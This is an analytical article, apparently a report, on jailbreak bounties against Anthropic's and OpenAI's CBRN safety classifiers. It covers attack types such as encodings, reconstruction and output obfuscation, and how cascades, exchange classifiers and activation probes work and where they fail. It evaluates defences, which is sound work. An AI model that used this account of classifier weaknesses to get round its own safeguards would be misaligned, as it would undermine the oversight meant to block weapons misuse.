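- prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads

Encodings and word substitution both exploit the fact that the output classifier has no access to the prompt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* cites this weakness as a reason the company later switched to an exchange classifier.

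The winners have said little publicly about the challenge. Asanova told HackerOne that it showed a "high return on investment for collaborative efforts", but her published remarks do not describe the attack.

### The 339 had already passed the first question

The usual summary of the demo is that 339 people tried to jailbreak the system and four succeeded. HackerOne reports "339 participants", and the main text of Anthropic's results also describes 339 people trying to break it, over more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours.

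Anthropic's count of 339 participants includes only people who passed at least one question. According to a footnote in the results, Anthropic wanted to know how the system performed against attackers with some jailbreaking experience. In total, 13,960 people tried the demo, holding more than 800,000 chats and spending an estimated 10,000 hours or more.

| | Passed at least one question | Everyone |
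|---|---|---|
| People | 339 | 13,960 |
| Chats | over 300,000 | over 800,000 |
| Estimated hours | about 3,700 | over 10,000 |
| Share who passed all eight levels | 1.2% | 0.03% |

Most of these people could arguably be left out. Subtracting the first column from the second leaves 13,621 who passed no levels. They spent roughly half an hour each, and many were probably just curious. The 339 who passed at least one level averaged about 11 hours and nearly 900 chats each.

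Still, Anthropic selected the 339 by their success, so the group leaves out anyone who worked hard but failed at the first level. The bounty defined active participants by how much they tried, and a similar rule for the demo would have given a number between 339 and 13,960.

About 2.4% of everyone who tried the demo passed the first question. Anthropic's chart instead shows 339 out of 339, because it includes only people who passed at least one question.

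Leike had already given the figure of 3,700 hours, along with 300,000 messages, in the post that The Decoder reported on 9 February, before the demo closed and before anyone was known to have found the universal jailbreak. If Anthropic did not update its estimate afterwards, the final total for the 339 participants is somewhat too low.

### Fifty hours or 3,700

Successful attackers spent an average of 50 hours on the attack that worked (the discovery time). The 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who passed at least one question, most of whom never got close to passing all eight levels.

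An attacker cannot count on succeeding in 50 hours, because he doesn't know in advance whether he will be one of the few who succeed. Dividing the 3,700 total hours by four gives 925 hours for each full pass, and if only the universal jailbreak counts, the figure is the full 3,700. But these totals include much unskilled effort, so a group that could recruit someone as good as the four winners would expect to need far fewer hours.

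In its safeguards report, Anthropic uses the 33-hour minimum and the 50-hour average as evidence that a universal jailbreak takes skilled attackers a lot of work. But the two figures cover all four full passes, and Anthropic judged only one of those clearly universal. The winning team needed at least 33 hours, but the report does not give its time separately.

According to the report, a successful strategy did not carry over easily to new questions. After passing seven levels, every winner needed at least three more hours of active work to pass the eighth. On question 6, participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

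These figures also combine universal jailbreaks with jailbreaks that worked on only some questions. Someone who uses a separate jailbreak for each question needs time to find a new one for the last. All four participants spent at least three hours on the last question, including Ismailov and Asanova, but those two may have spent that time finding the strategy that worked on all eight. If so, the three hours were part of the time it took to discover the jailbreak and are a poor guide to how quickly it would have worked on a ninth question.

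If each further question took three hours, a project that needed 36 answers would take 108 hours of jailbreaking. An attacker with months available could do that, but he would have no grader to check whether each answer was good enough.

The demo was cheap for Anthropic. It paid $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours participants spent, compared with about $20 an hour in the bounty. If the total was 10,000 hours, the demo's rate falls to $5.50. The four winners' discovery times averaged 50 hours, or 200 in total, so they earned about $275 an hour.

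### How detailed the winning answers were

A participant could pass all eight levels without getting the answers an unrestricted model would give. For each question, Anthropic published the average score of the jailbreak answers that passed and the average score of helpful-only answers. The last column below shows the first average divided by the second.

| Question | Passing jailbreaks, average score | Pass mark | Helpful-only answers, average score | Jailbreaks as share of helpful-only |
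|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |

The eight percentages average about 71%. Anthropic writes that the helpful-only score is "consistently much higher" than the jailbreak score. This is true of seven questions, but on question 2 the jailbreaks scored higher than the helpful-only model.

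The result for question 2 probably comes from the way Anthropic calculated the averages. The jailbreak average leaves out every answer that failed, and nothing suggests that the helpful-only average does the same. Suppose the helpful-only model answered question 2 five times and scored 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The average would be 4.4, as in the table. Without the 3, which is below the pass mark, it would be 4.75, almost the same as the jailbreak average. So participants got answers to question 2 that were about as detailed as an unrestricted model's, but the result does not show that jailbreaking improved Claude's chemistry.

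On six of the eight questions, the average passing answer scored within 0.2 points of the pass mark. Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved to the next question as soon as they passed, so the scores do not show how much more detail they could have extracted.

Even so, the scores are evidence that the jailbreaks degraded Claude's answers. An attack that only switched off the safeguards would have produced answers like the helpful-only model's, averaging about 6.8 on question 1, well above the pass mark of 4. The actual average of 4.2 suggests that participants were getting weaker answers and improving them until they barely passed. On question 6, where the pass mark was low compared with the helpful-only score, passing answers beat the mark by an average of two points but still reached only 63% of the helpful-only score.

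The pass marks also make the demo harder to compare with the bounty, which used the half-detail threshold. In the demo, four of the eight marks equal half the helpful-only average, rounded up to a whole point. The marks for questions 2, 4 and 8 are a point higher, and the mark for question 6 is a point lower. Overall, the demo was slightly stricter about detail, but it had two fewer questions.

### Why the two contests need not disagree

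The bounty ended without a universal jailbreak after an estimated 4,720 hours, and the demo produced one after about 3,700. Chance alone could easily account for this difference, so it doesn't show that the demo's classifiers were weaker.

If attackers find universal jailbreaks independently and at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, a contest of 4,720 hours would produce 4,720 / 3,700, or about 1.28, on average. The chance of finding none would be e^(−1.28), or about 28%. The estimate of the bounty's hours ranges from 3,242 to 7,417, and over that range the chance falls from 42% to 13%.

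The comparison also depends on which hours are counted. The bounty's 4,720 hours included time spent by participants who found nothing, so the closest equivalent for the demo is its total of 10,000 hours or more. At one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours, the bounty's participants would have found none about 62% of the time. If Senft-Grupp's borderline jailbreak counts as universal, the demo's rate is two per 3,700 hours instead of one, and the chance of the bounty's participants finding none falls to about 8%.

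A rate based on one discovery is very uncertain, but the contests can be compared without estimating it. If both systems were equally hard to break per hour, and attackers found one universal jailbreak in the contests' combined 8,420 hours, the chance that they would find it in the demo is 3,700 / 8,420, or about 44%, so the result would not be surprising.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, because all four full passes came in the last two days, after each winner had spent at least 33 hours on the challenge. This suggests that success depends on one person or team spending many hours learning the system. If so, 20 people who each try for 50 hours are more likely to succeed than 1,000 people who each try for one hour, although the total hours are equal. The number of participants in each contest who worked for more than 33 hours would be more informative than the total hours worked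 by all participants.

The two contests also tested different systems under different conditions. The bounty prototype covered all CBRN weapons and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so attackers had far fewer ways to word a request that it would accept. Demo participants got far more feedback and could win more money for a universal jailbreak. These differences would make a universal jailbreak easier to find in the demo, but we can't measure how much easier from only one discovery between the two contests.

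### Willison's objection to counting only universal jailbreaks

On the day the demo opened, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog about language models, said he was disappointed that Anthropic's 2024 bounty had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a partial one "would still be a result that demonstrated concerning gaps" in the protection.

His criticism also applies here, because the demo set the same goal. Anthropic did publish a chart of how many people passed each level. 339 people passed the first question, six passed the seventh, and four passed the last. But participants worked through the levels in order, so the chart probably understates how often partial bypasses were possible. Someone stuck on question 3 might have been able to get an answer to question 6, but never had the chance to try. The bounty was better in this respect, because its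 participants could report answers to any of the ten questions.

Anthropic's defence relies on a scenario in which a novice needs dozens of answers, so its strength depends on what the novice can find elsewhere. Willison pasted the demo's first question into the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model and got a confident answer with a disclaimer at the end. He did not check whether the answer was correct or detailed enough to pass Anthropic's grader, so this is only an anecdote. But if other models can supply most of the answers, an attacker might need only a partial bypass.

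The two non-universal full passes support Willison's argument more strongly than any partial bypass does. Tagliabue and Aldana got detailed answers to all eight questions, as the winning team did. The lack of a universal jailbreak would matter to an attacker only if he needed more than those eight answers and had to find a new jailbreak for each further question.

### How the demo differed from real misuse

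Sharma and colleagues point out two ways in which the demo was easier than a real attack. The first is the grader's feedback, which a real attacker would not have. The winners relied heavily on this feedback, which ran to 40 rounds on question 6. In a real project, each of those rounds might have meant a failed experiment.

The second is that Anthropic did nothing to stop participants during the week. On a live service, it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. This rapid response would be most useful while attackers are still searching for a jailbreak, because dozens of hours of trial and error are likely to produce many blocked messages. Attackers could make themselves harder to notice by spreading the work across several accounts. Once they have a jailbreak that works reliably, they trigger the classifiers much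 less often, so Anthropic has less evidence for detecting them.

Other features of the demo made it harder than real misuse. It lasted a week, while in Anthropic's scenario the attacker has weeks or months. Participants had to find their own jailbreaks, but a real attacker could copy one posted online without spending any of the 50 hours. The questions were also fixed, and Anthropic notes that a real attacker might need answers to questions that are easier to jailbreak. Anthropic also expects attackers to improve with practice, since few language models had classifier safeguards at the time, although it expects defenders to improve too.

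Anthropic later deployed different classifiers from the ones tested in the demo. The production classifiers are smaller, which saves money, and Anthropic set a lower target for the share of harmless messages they may block. Anthropic acknowledges that both changes could leave the deployed system less robust than the demo's results imply.

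## Anthropic's deployed classifiers and their bounties, May 2025 to January 2026

In May 2025, three months after the demo closed, Anthropic opened a bounty on an updated classifier system that it was about to deploy. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the system, which was guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). Entry was again by invitation through HackerOne, and the questions again concerned CBRN weapons. The contest ended on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Opus 4, with classifiers in place and moved the participants to a new bounty on that model with no closing date.

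Anthropic switched on the classifiers for Opus 4 as a precaution, though it had not established that the model needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, so the company could no longer rule out the need. Anthropic said it might switch the classifiers off if further testing showed that the model fell short of the danger threshold. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although Anthropic was considering other CBRN threats. Customers with a legitimate need for the blocked material could apply for an exemption.

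### One day in five to ten

Anthropic's policy required safeguards that would make Opus 4 "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic did not think it could turn this into a precise target. In its safeguards report, it interpreted the requirement to mean that it must identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in their way. It acknowledged that someone could read the policy more strictly.

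Anthropic considers the most likely route to misuse to be a novice finding a highly effective universal jailbreak by searching the internet for a word like "jailbreak". It did not promise to prevent this entirely, and expected such jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

That forecast depends on how often public jailbreaks appear and how long each one works. If a jailbreak works for D days before Anthropic fixes it, and the next one appears G days after the fix, jailbreaks are available for D / (D + G) of the time. Anthropic estimated that adjusting the classifiers would often take one to ten days. If each repair took ten days, one public jailbreak every 50 to 100 days would use up the whole allowance. A bypass that required a new kind of defence would take weeks to months to fix, and one that took two months would be available for 16% of a year.

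Anthropic gave several reasons for expecting to do at least this well. Universal jailbreaks take skilled people a long time to find. Few people have a motive to look for them, because the classifiers block a narrow range of subjects and legitimate researchers can get exemptions. Anthropic pays people bounties to report jailbreaks instead of publishing them, and contractors watch public forums and black markets for any that get out. The company also expected each repair to block some attacks that nobody had tried yet, making the system better over time.

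The forecast is an average over days, so a jailbreak that works for ten consecutive days in every hundred would meet it just as well as one that works one day in every ten. An attacker with three dozen prepared questions could ask them all within those ten days. This is less worrying under Anthropic's main scenario, in which a novice needs advice over weeks or months, but that scenario is the company's judgement, based on consultations with experts, and no jailbreak contest can test it.

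### The tests before launch

Anthropic had never deployed a system of this kind, so it had no direct measurement of how often public jailbreaks would appear. It relied on tests of the classifiers it intended to release and on the demo, although the demo had tested different classifiers on different weapons.

In the largest of these tests, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions to produce 10,000 examples. It left out ways of disguising the questions that were too complicated for a helpful-only model to follow. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the examples. Anthropic also collected prompts from earlier bounty testing that had drawn out answers at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's. The new system blocked 98.3% of these prompts, while the earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of attack, blocked 93.1%, so about a quarter as many got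 through the new one.

The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions or their answers on WMDP and 72.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test, two public benchmarks of hazardous biology. Both benchmarks leave out the most dangerous questions, and a good classifier should let some of the rest through, so these lower figures are not alarming.

All of these tests used existing attacks. They could show that the new classifiers handled old attacks better, but not how long someone would need to develop a new attack against them. Tramèr and colleagues had repeatedly found this gap in tests of image defences. Attackers could adapt to the new classifiers in the May bounty and in tests by Anthropic's own teams and outside partners, but Anthropic reported those results only briefly. The attackers had found several ways to extract information, mostly in a badly degraded form, and the company had remedies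 for them.

Anthropic tested how much one jailbreak would help a novice. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, to spend up to 16 hours writing a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that ran an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model scored significantly higher than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with internet search, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems.

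This trial is some of the most useful evidence in the report because it measures what an attacker would gain. But with only eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also warns against assuming other jailbreaks would be equally useless.

Later tests support that warning. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, while it followed the instructions of one of two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first and 49% with the second. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first jailbreak removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. The researchers conclude that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that impair the model less.

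### Retraining after a bypass

The safeguards report covers rapid response, in which Anthropic retrains or adjusts a classifier soon after someone reports a bypass. A language model generates many variations of the reported jailbreak, and the company trains the classifier to block them. This is meant to teach the classifier to recognise the method as well as the particular prompt.

To test this, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 bounty by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier prompts and tried it on the later ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although putting a new classifier into production could take days.

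Splitting the prompts by date was sensible, because a defender also has to use past attacks to prepare for future ones. But the people who wrote the later prompts had never encountered the retrained classifier. They were still attacking the 2024 prototype, often by refining their earlier ideas, so the two halves probably had a lot in common. A real attacker would change a jailbreak that stopped working, and Anthropic reports that retraining works less well against attacks that differ from the training examples.

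The high starting rate also makes the reduction look more impressive. When Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the same contest's prompts through the complete prototype, only 0.5% succeeded. The initial rate of 11% suggests that the experiment began with a much weaker defence and that retraining brought it to about the level the prototype had already reached. Differences in grading might explain part of the gap between the 11% and 0.5% rates.

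Retraining also raised the share of harmless GPQA biology questions that the classifier blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would correct this. If it does not, repairing one bypass after another could leave a company with a classifier that biologists cannot use.

The test shows that Anthropic can quickly produce a classifier that blocks a known attack and close variants of it. For the forecast to hold, Anthropic would also have to notice the jailbreak and deploy the fix, and in May 2025 it had no track record of doing either on a live service.

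### Judging the answer beside the prompt

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a redesign that addressed two kinds of attack to which the older arrangement of separate input and output classifiers was vulnerable. In what their paper calls reconstruction, the attacker scatters a harmful request through harmless-looking text and has the model reassemble it. In output obfuscation, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without seeing the prompt.

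An exchange classifier evaluates the prompt, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. This makes both kinds of attack harder. A request scattered through the prompt often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it, and a disguised answer is easier to interpret alongside the prompt's instructions for disguising it.

The change needed no new training method. The researchers had built the input classifier from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they found it also worked well when they gave it the answer too. But the old output classifier used a smaller model, so having Haiku check every answer raised the classifiers' total compute by about 50%.

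### Sending only suspicious messages to the expensive classifier

To reduce the computation needed, the researchers added a first classifier that uses less compute. It checks all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not affect the user, so the developer can make the first classifier very sensitive.

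The savings come from running the second classifier on only the 10% or so of traffic that the first passes on. The first classifier costs about a third as much to run. If the second costs 1 unit per message, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from reducing its cost.

The complete cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Updating the second-stage classifier alone would have cut compute threefold, so the cascade and all other changes account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

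An attacker now needs to fool only the first stage, which uses the least compute, because the second stage never evaluates what the first lets through. To compensate, the researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal test data. A bounty is needed to test whether it also catches attacks unlike those in the data.

### Using the model's own activations

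The final design replaces the first classifier with a linear probe. As Claude processes each token, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it has read and written so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. For token t, with the activations from all layers joined into one list ψₜ, the score is

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

where W holds the weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ converts the score into an estimated probability of harm, as in the 2025 output classifier.

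The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that Claude already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe is hard to train because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. A harmful answer may start with the same harmless paragraph as an innocent one. If training penalises the probe equally at every token, the probe will learn to give that shared opening a probability of harm near one half, although it contains nothing harmful.

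The researchers made two changes. They first averaged the scores over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M (the last subscript is t − M + 1)

Anthropic averages the classifier's scores over M tokens, so one odd token cannot trigger a block unless its neighbours also look harmful. M = 16 was the best value it tried. When the classifier is running, Anthropic instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

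They then weighted the loss towards tokens at which the probe sees harm. For an answer with T tokens, the loss is

L = Σₜ wₜ · L_BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Both sums run from token M to token T. L_BCE and y mean the same as in the 2025 loss, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A very large τ weights all tokens equally, while a τ close to zero puts all the weight on the highest score. The researchers used τ = 1.

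Suppose a harmful answer has a harmless opening that scores −3 at 80 positions, followed by harmful text that scores +3 at 20. With equal weights, the average loss would be about 2.45, nearly all of it from the opening, which the probe scored correctly. With softmax weights, the last 20 positions receive 99% of the weight and the loss is only 0.08, so the probe can give the opening low scores without a significant penalty.

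False alarms have the opposite effect. If a harmless answer scores +3 at one position and −3 at the other 99, that one mistake receives about 80% of the weight and the loss is again about 2.45. This matches how the system works in use, where one high score is enough to stop the answer. The 2025 system used a cumulative maximum for the same purpose, but the newer loss spreads the correction over several tokens and did better in a direct comparison.

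On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier contests, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the lightweight classifier it was meant to replace and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the safeguard flagged it at any point in the answer. They note that this may overstate the results, because some harmful text could have reached the user before the flag.

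The probe and the external classifier also made different mistakes. Their rankings of the attacks agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers, so combining the probe with a classifier helped more than combining two classifiers. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then decides using a combined score, 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

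Anthropic says in its announcement that probes are harder to fool because a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. A 2017 result gives some reason to doubt this. Carlini and Wagner completely defeated a detector that took its input from the inner layers of an image classifier, although they had full access to the system they attacked and Claude's users do not. The 7,000 recorded attacks cannot show whether probes are harder to fool, because the attackers were not trying to fool one.

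### The four systems compared

Paid attackers tested each stage of the redesign by looking for one strategy that would get the model to answer all eight CBRN questions they were given. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight at the half-detail threshold. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| | Input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Probe and classifier |
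|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model guarded | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Attackers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discovery time | 27 hours on average for the universal jailbreaks | 100 hours for the universal jailbreak | 33 hours on average for the five vulnerabilities | 30 hours for the one vulnerability |
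| Cost of classifiers, relative to the first system | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues write only that no jailbreak of the cascade answered all eight questions with a level of detail "similar to" an unguarded model's. They may mean the half-detail threshold they use elsewhere, or something stricter.

The contests are undated, but the models used suggest when they took place. The first column probably describes the May 2025 bounty, which also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two tests on Opus 4 would then belong to the programme that began on 22 May, and the test on Sonnet 4.5 would be the latest. If this is right, participants found four universal jailbreaks in the launch classifiers shortly before Anthropic released Opus 4. The safeguards report mentions only "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks",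 which would be accurate but vague.

The 27-hour average is also much shorter than the 50 hours that successful attackers needed in the demo. Anthropic had warned that its production classifiers might be weaker than the demo's. But some participants had been attacking such systems since 2024, and they reported their own hours, whereas Anthropic had estimated the hours for the demo.

The reduction in compute is much clearer than the gain in robustness. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% on Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the 2025 redesign. Part of that drop is presumably because Opus 4 is larger than the model in the earlier estimate, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage.

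The refusal rates compare less favourably than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% of queries as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the 0.38% was an increase in refusals that was not statistically significant. The new rate is about a third lower than that of the first system in the table and higher than those of the two systems in between. It comes from a month in which the classifiers ran on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic without blocking anything, while the other three rates come from each system's first week in production.

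### How strong is the evidence of improvement?

The newest system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the first system's rate of 13 per 695,000 queries, the 198,000 queries sent to the newest system would have uncovered 3.7 on average. If discoveries are independent, a system only as good as the first would have about a 12% chance (e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7)) of showing one or none.

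That calculation treats the first system's rate as known exactly, but it is uncertain too because it is based on only 13 finds. Another approach is to pool the 14 finds from both systems and assume the systems are equally robust. Each find then has a 198 in 893 chance of being in the newer system, and the chance that one or none of the 14 would be there is about 15%.

The evidence that exchange classifiers helped is somewhat stronger. The three newer systems, which used them, had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to those three would occur between 4% and 5% of the time. There is almost no evidence that the final system is more robust than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, the final system would be expected to have 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and it would have one or none 48% of the time. A reasonable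 reading is that the exchange classifier improved robustness and the probe reduced the compute it needed.

Even these figures are based on treating queries as independent trials, which they are not. A participant may send thousands of queries while refining one idea, and one talented person can make several finds. With so few finds, two or three unusually good participants in the first contest could explain much of the difference.

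The rate of vulnerabilities per query also depends on how much participants automate their work. They sent the newest system 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, an average of 114 an hour. If they had used more automation to send twice as many queries and found no more vulnerabilities, the rate would have halved without any change in the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using their access for other purposes. This could also exclude a careful attacker who rarely triggered a refusal.

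Anthropic changed the rules between the second and third contests, which makes the first two systems hard to compare with the last two. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones and their marking schemes for practice. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It added a 5% bonus for each answer that had at least 75% of the detail in an unguarded model's answer.

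The bonus fixed a fault in the 2024 bounty, which gave participants no reason to go beyond half detail. Overall, the new rules probably made the later contests better tests of universal jailbreaks. They could have raised or lowered the count of high-risk vulnerabilities, because someone with an attack that answered six questions now had less reason to submit it and more reason to keep improving it. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the four new questions were harder than the old ones.

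Discovery times are also weak evidence. The researchers report that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours, but that is the time of the only vulnerability found in it. The more vulnerabilities a contest uncovers, the more likely one of them came quickly, and the researchers acknowledge that such figures depend heavily on the amount of testing. The cascade's average discovery time was 33 hours, slightly longer than the final system's 30.

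### Zero universal jailbreaks, again

Anthropic described the final system as having "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 580 hours, they would still find none in 1,736 hours about 5% of the time. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that finding a universal jailbreak takes more than about 580 collective hours, but it supports little beyond that. Even using Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours", the same reasoning gives more than 1,000 hours for the 2024 prototype, so the newer finding of no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence. However, the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

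Comparing the systems by number of queries leads to a similar conclusion. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the first system. At that rate, they would find an average of 1.1 in 198,000 queries, and would find none 32% of the time.

The cascade shows that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. Participants sent it 569,000 queries, nearly three times as many as the final system received, and did not find one. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. They do not name the experts or give the number of jailbreaks or hours involved.

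The announcement concerns the final system, so this does not contradict it. But the experts' success shows that a bounty can end without a universal jailbreak even when such jailbreaks exist and other people can find them. The experts may have had more skill, more time or better tools. Whatever the reason, an estimate of collective hours from one group of attackers does not apply to another. The final system differs from the cascade mainly in using a probe, and the footnote gives no reason to think the same experts would have failed against it.

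### The forecast nine months later

In a February 2026 risk report on its models, Anthropic revisited its forecast and said it had not become aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak of the deployed classifiers since May 2025. On that measure the forecast, which had allowed for such a jailbreak on one day in five to ten, was too pessimistic. The contractors who monitor private forums had not found one either, but Anthropic admits that they may not have gained access to the places where people share them.

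Bounty participants and outside testers privately found jailbreaks that Anthropic said "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". The company had fixed all but the most recent, which it was still working on, but gave no repair times. The forecast had assumed that public jailbreaks would appear occasionally and that Anthropic would fix them quickly. None appeared in public, so the slow repairs did not count against the forecast. If someone had published one of the private jailbreaks, anyone could have used it until Anthropic fixed it.

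Anthropic also did less monitoring than it had planned. In its safeguards report, it had counted on larger classifiers to identify jailbreaks in actual use by examining conversations afterwards, when they would not have to keep up with a live chat. By February the company had given this lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough". It would therefore depend more on people reporting jailbreaks or posting them where its contractors could see them, and would find it harder to notice a group that kept a jailbreak secret.

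The bounty had grown, with more than 100 participants active in an average month. Anthropic also ran a dedicated contest before each significant change to the classifiers. The risk report lists a maximum reward of $45,000, while Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a help page from March, lists $35,000. Anthropic gives participants free access to attack the classifiers that guard its most advanced model, which lets it observe their attempts and train on them.

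Participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to the help page, they may not reveal any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, and they may not describe the questions or the classifiers. The programme is meant to keep working jailbreaks secret, since the forecast concerns public ones. But because the secrecy also covers fixed jailbreaks, outsiders can't check how serious they were or how long the fixes took. Almost everything known about the bounty's results after May 2025 comes from Anthropic.

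In the largest known gap in the safeguards, which did not involve a jailbreak, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The company disclosed this in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. In the 2025 report, Anthropic had said that it expected periods when its output classifiers were down and harmful requests got answers to be rare, and that it would treat them as somewhat worse than periods when a universal jailbreak was available.

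The public could not use these platforms, so the gap does not count as a publicly available jailbreak under the forecast. But anyone with access could have questioned the model without a classifier, with no need for skill or 30 hours of trial and error. In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic described who could use its models without classifiers: up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, users of its product for classified government networks, and a few hundred others. The 50,000 do not appear in the published description.

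## OpenAI's biology bounties, July 2025 to 2026

OpenAI announced its first biology bounty on 17 July 2025, two months after Anthropic deployed its classifiers on Claude Opus 4. It released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user, the same day. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was acting as a precaution. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but decided to treat it as though it could.

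OpenAI has since run contests on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and in July 2026 it made the bounty permanent. It published the contest rules but does not appear to have published any results.

### Sorting by topic before judging danger

OpenAI trains the main model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers about dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve either medicine or a weapon. Two other models then check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. A fast topic classifier decides whether the text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model determines where the answer falls in OpenAI's list of biological threats and whether the user may see it.

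Anthropic's two-stage cascade has a similar structure, but its first stage checks for harm, while OpenAI's has the easier task of detecting whether a conversation is about biology. Making a dangerous request sound innocent doesn't get it past OpenAI's first stage if it is still recognisably about biology. An attacker has to hide the subject in a way that the main model can still understand. The drawback is that the slower model also has to check many harmless conversations about biology.

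In OpenAI's tests, the topic classifier recognised 96% of biological content. The reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard test set, which included jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version. About 35% of what it flagged in that set was permissible, and OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous material.

The main model, without any monitor, responded safely to 88% of the prompts that expert red teamers had written to defeat it. If the layers failed independently at these rates, about 2.4% of such prompts would get past all of them. This estimate is a best case, and it is rough because the test sets differed.

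The last layer acts on accounts. Automated systems and human reviewers scan conversations, ban people who seem to be seeking a biological weapon, and look for banned users who return under new names. In extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police. OpenAI tested this layer on two days of red-team traffic. Every active red teamer was flagged for human review, and staff banned their accounts. But red teamers send dangerous requests all day, which makes them far easier to notice than someone using a jailbreak that already works.

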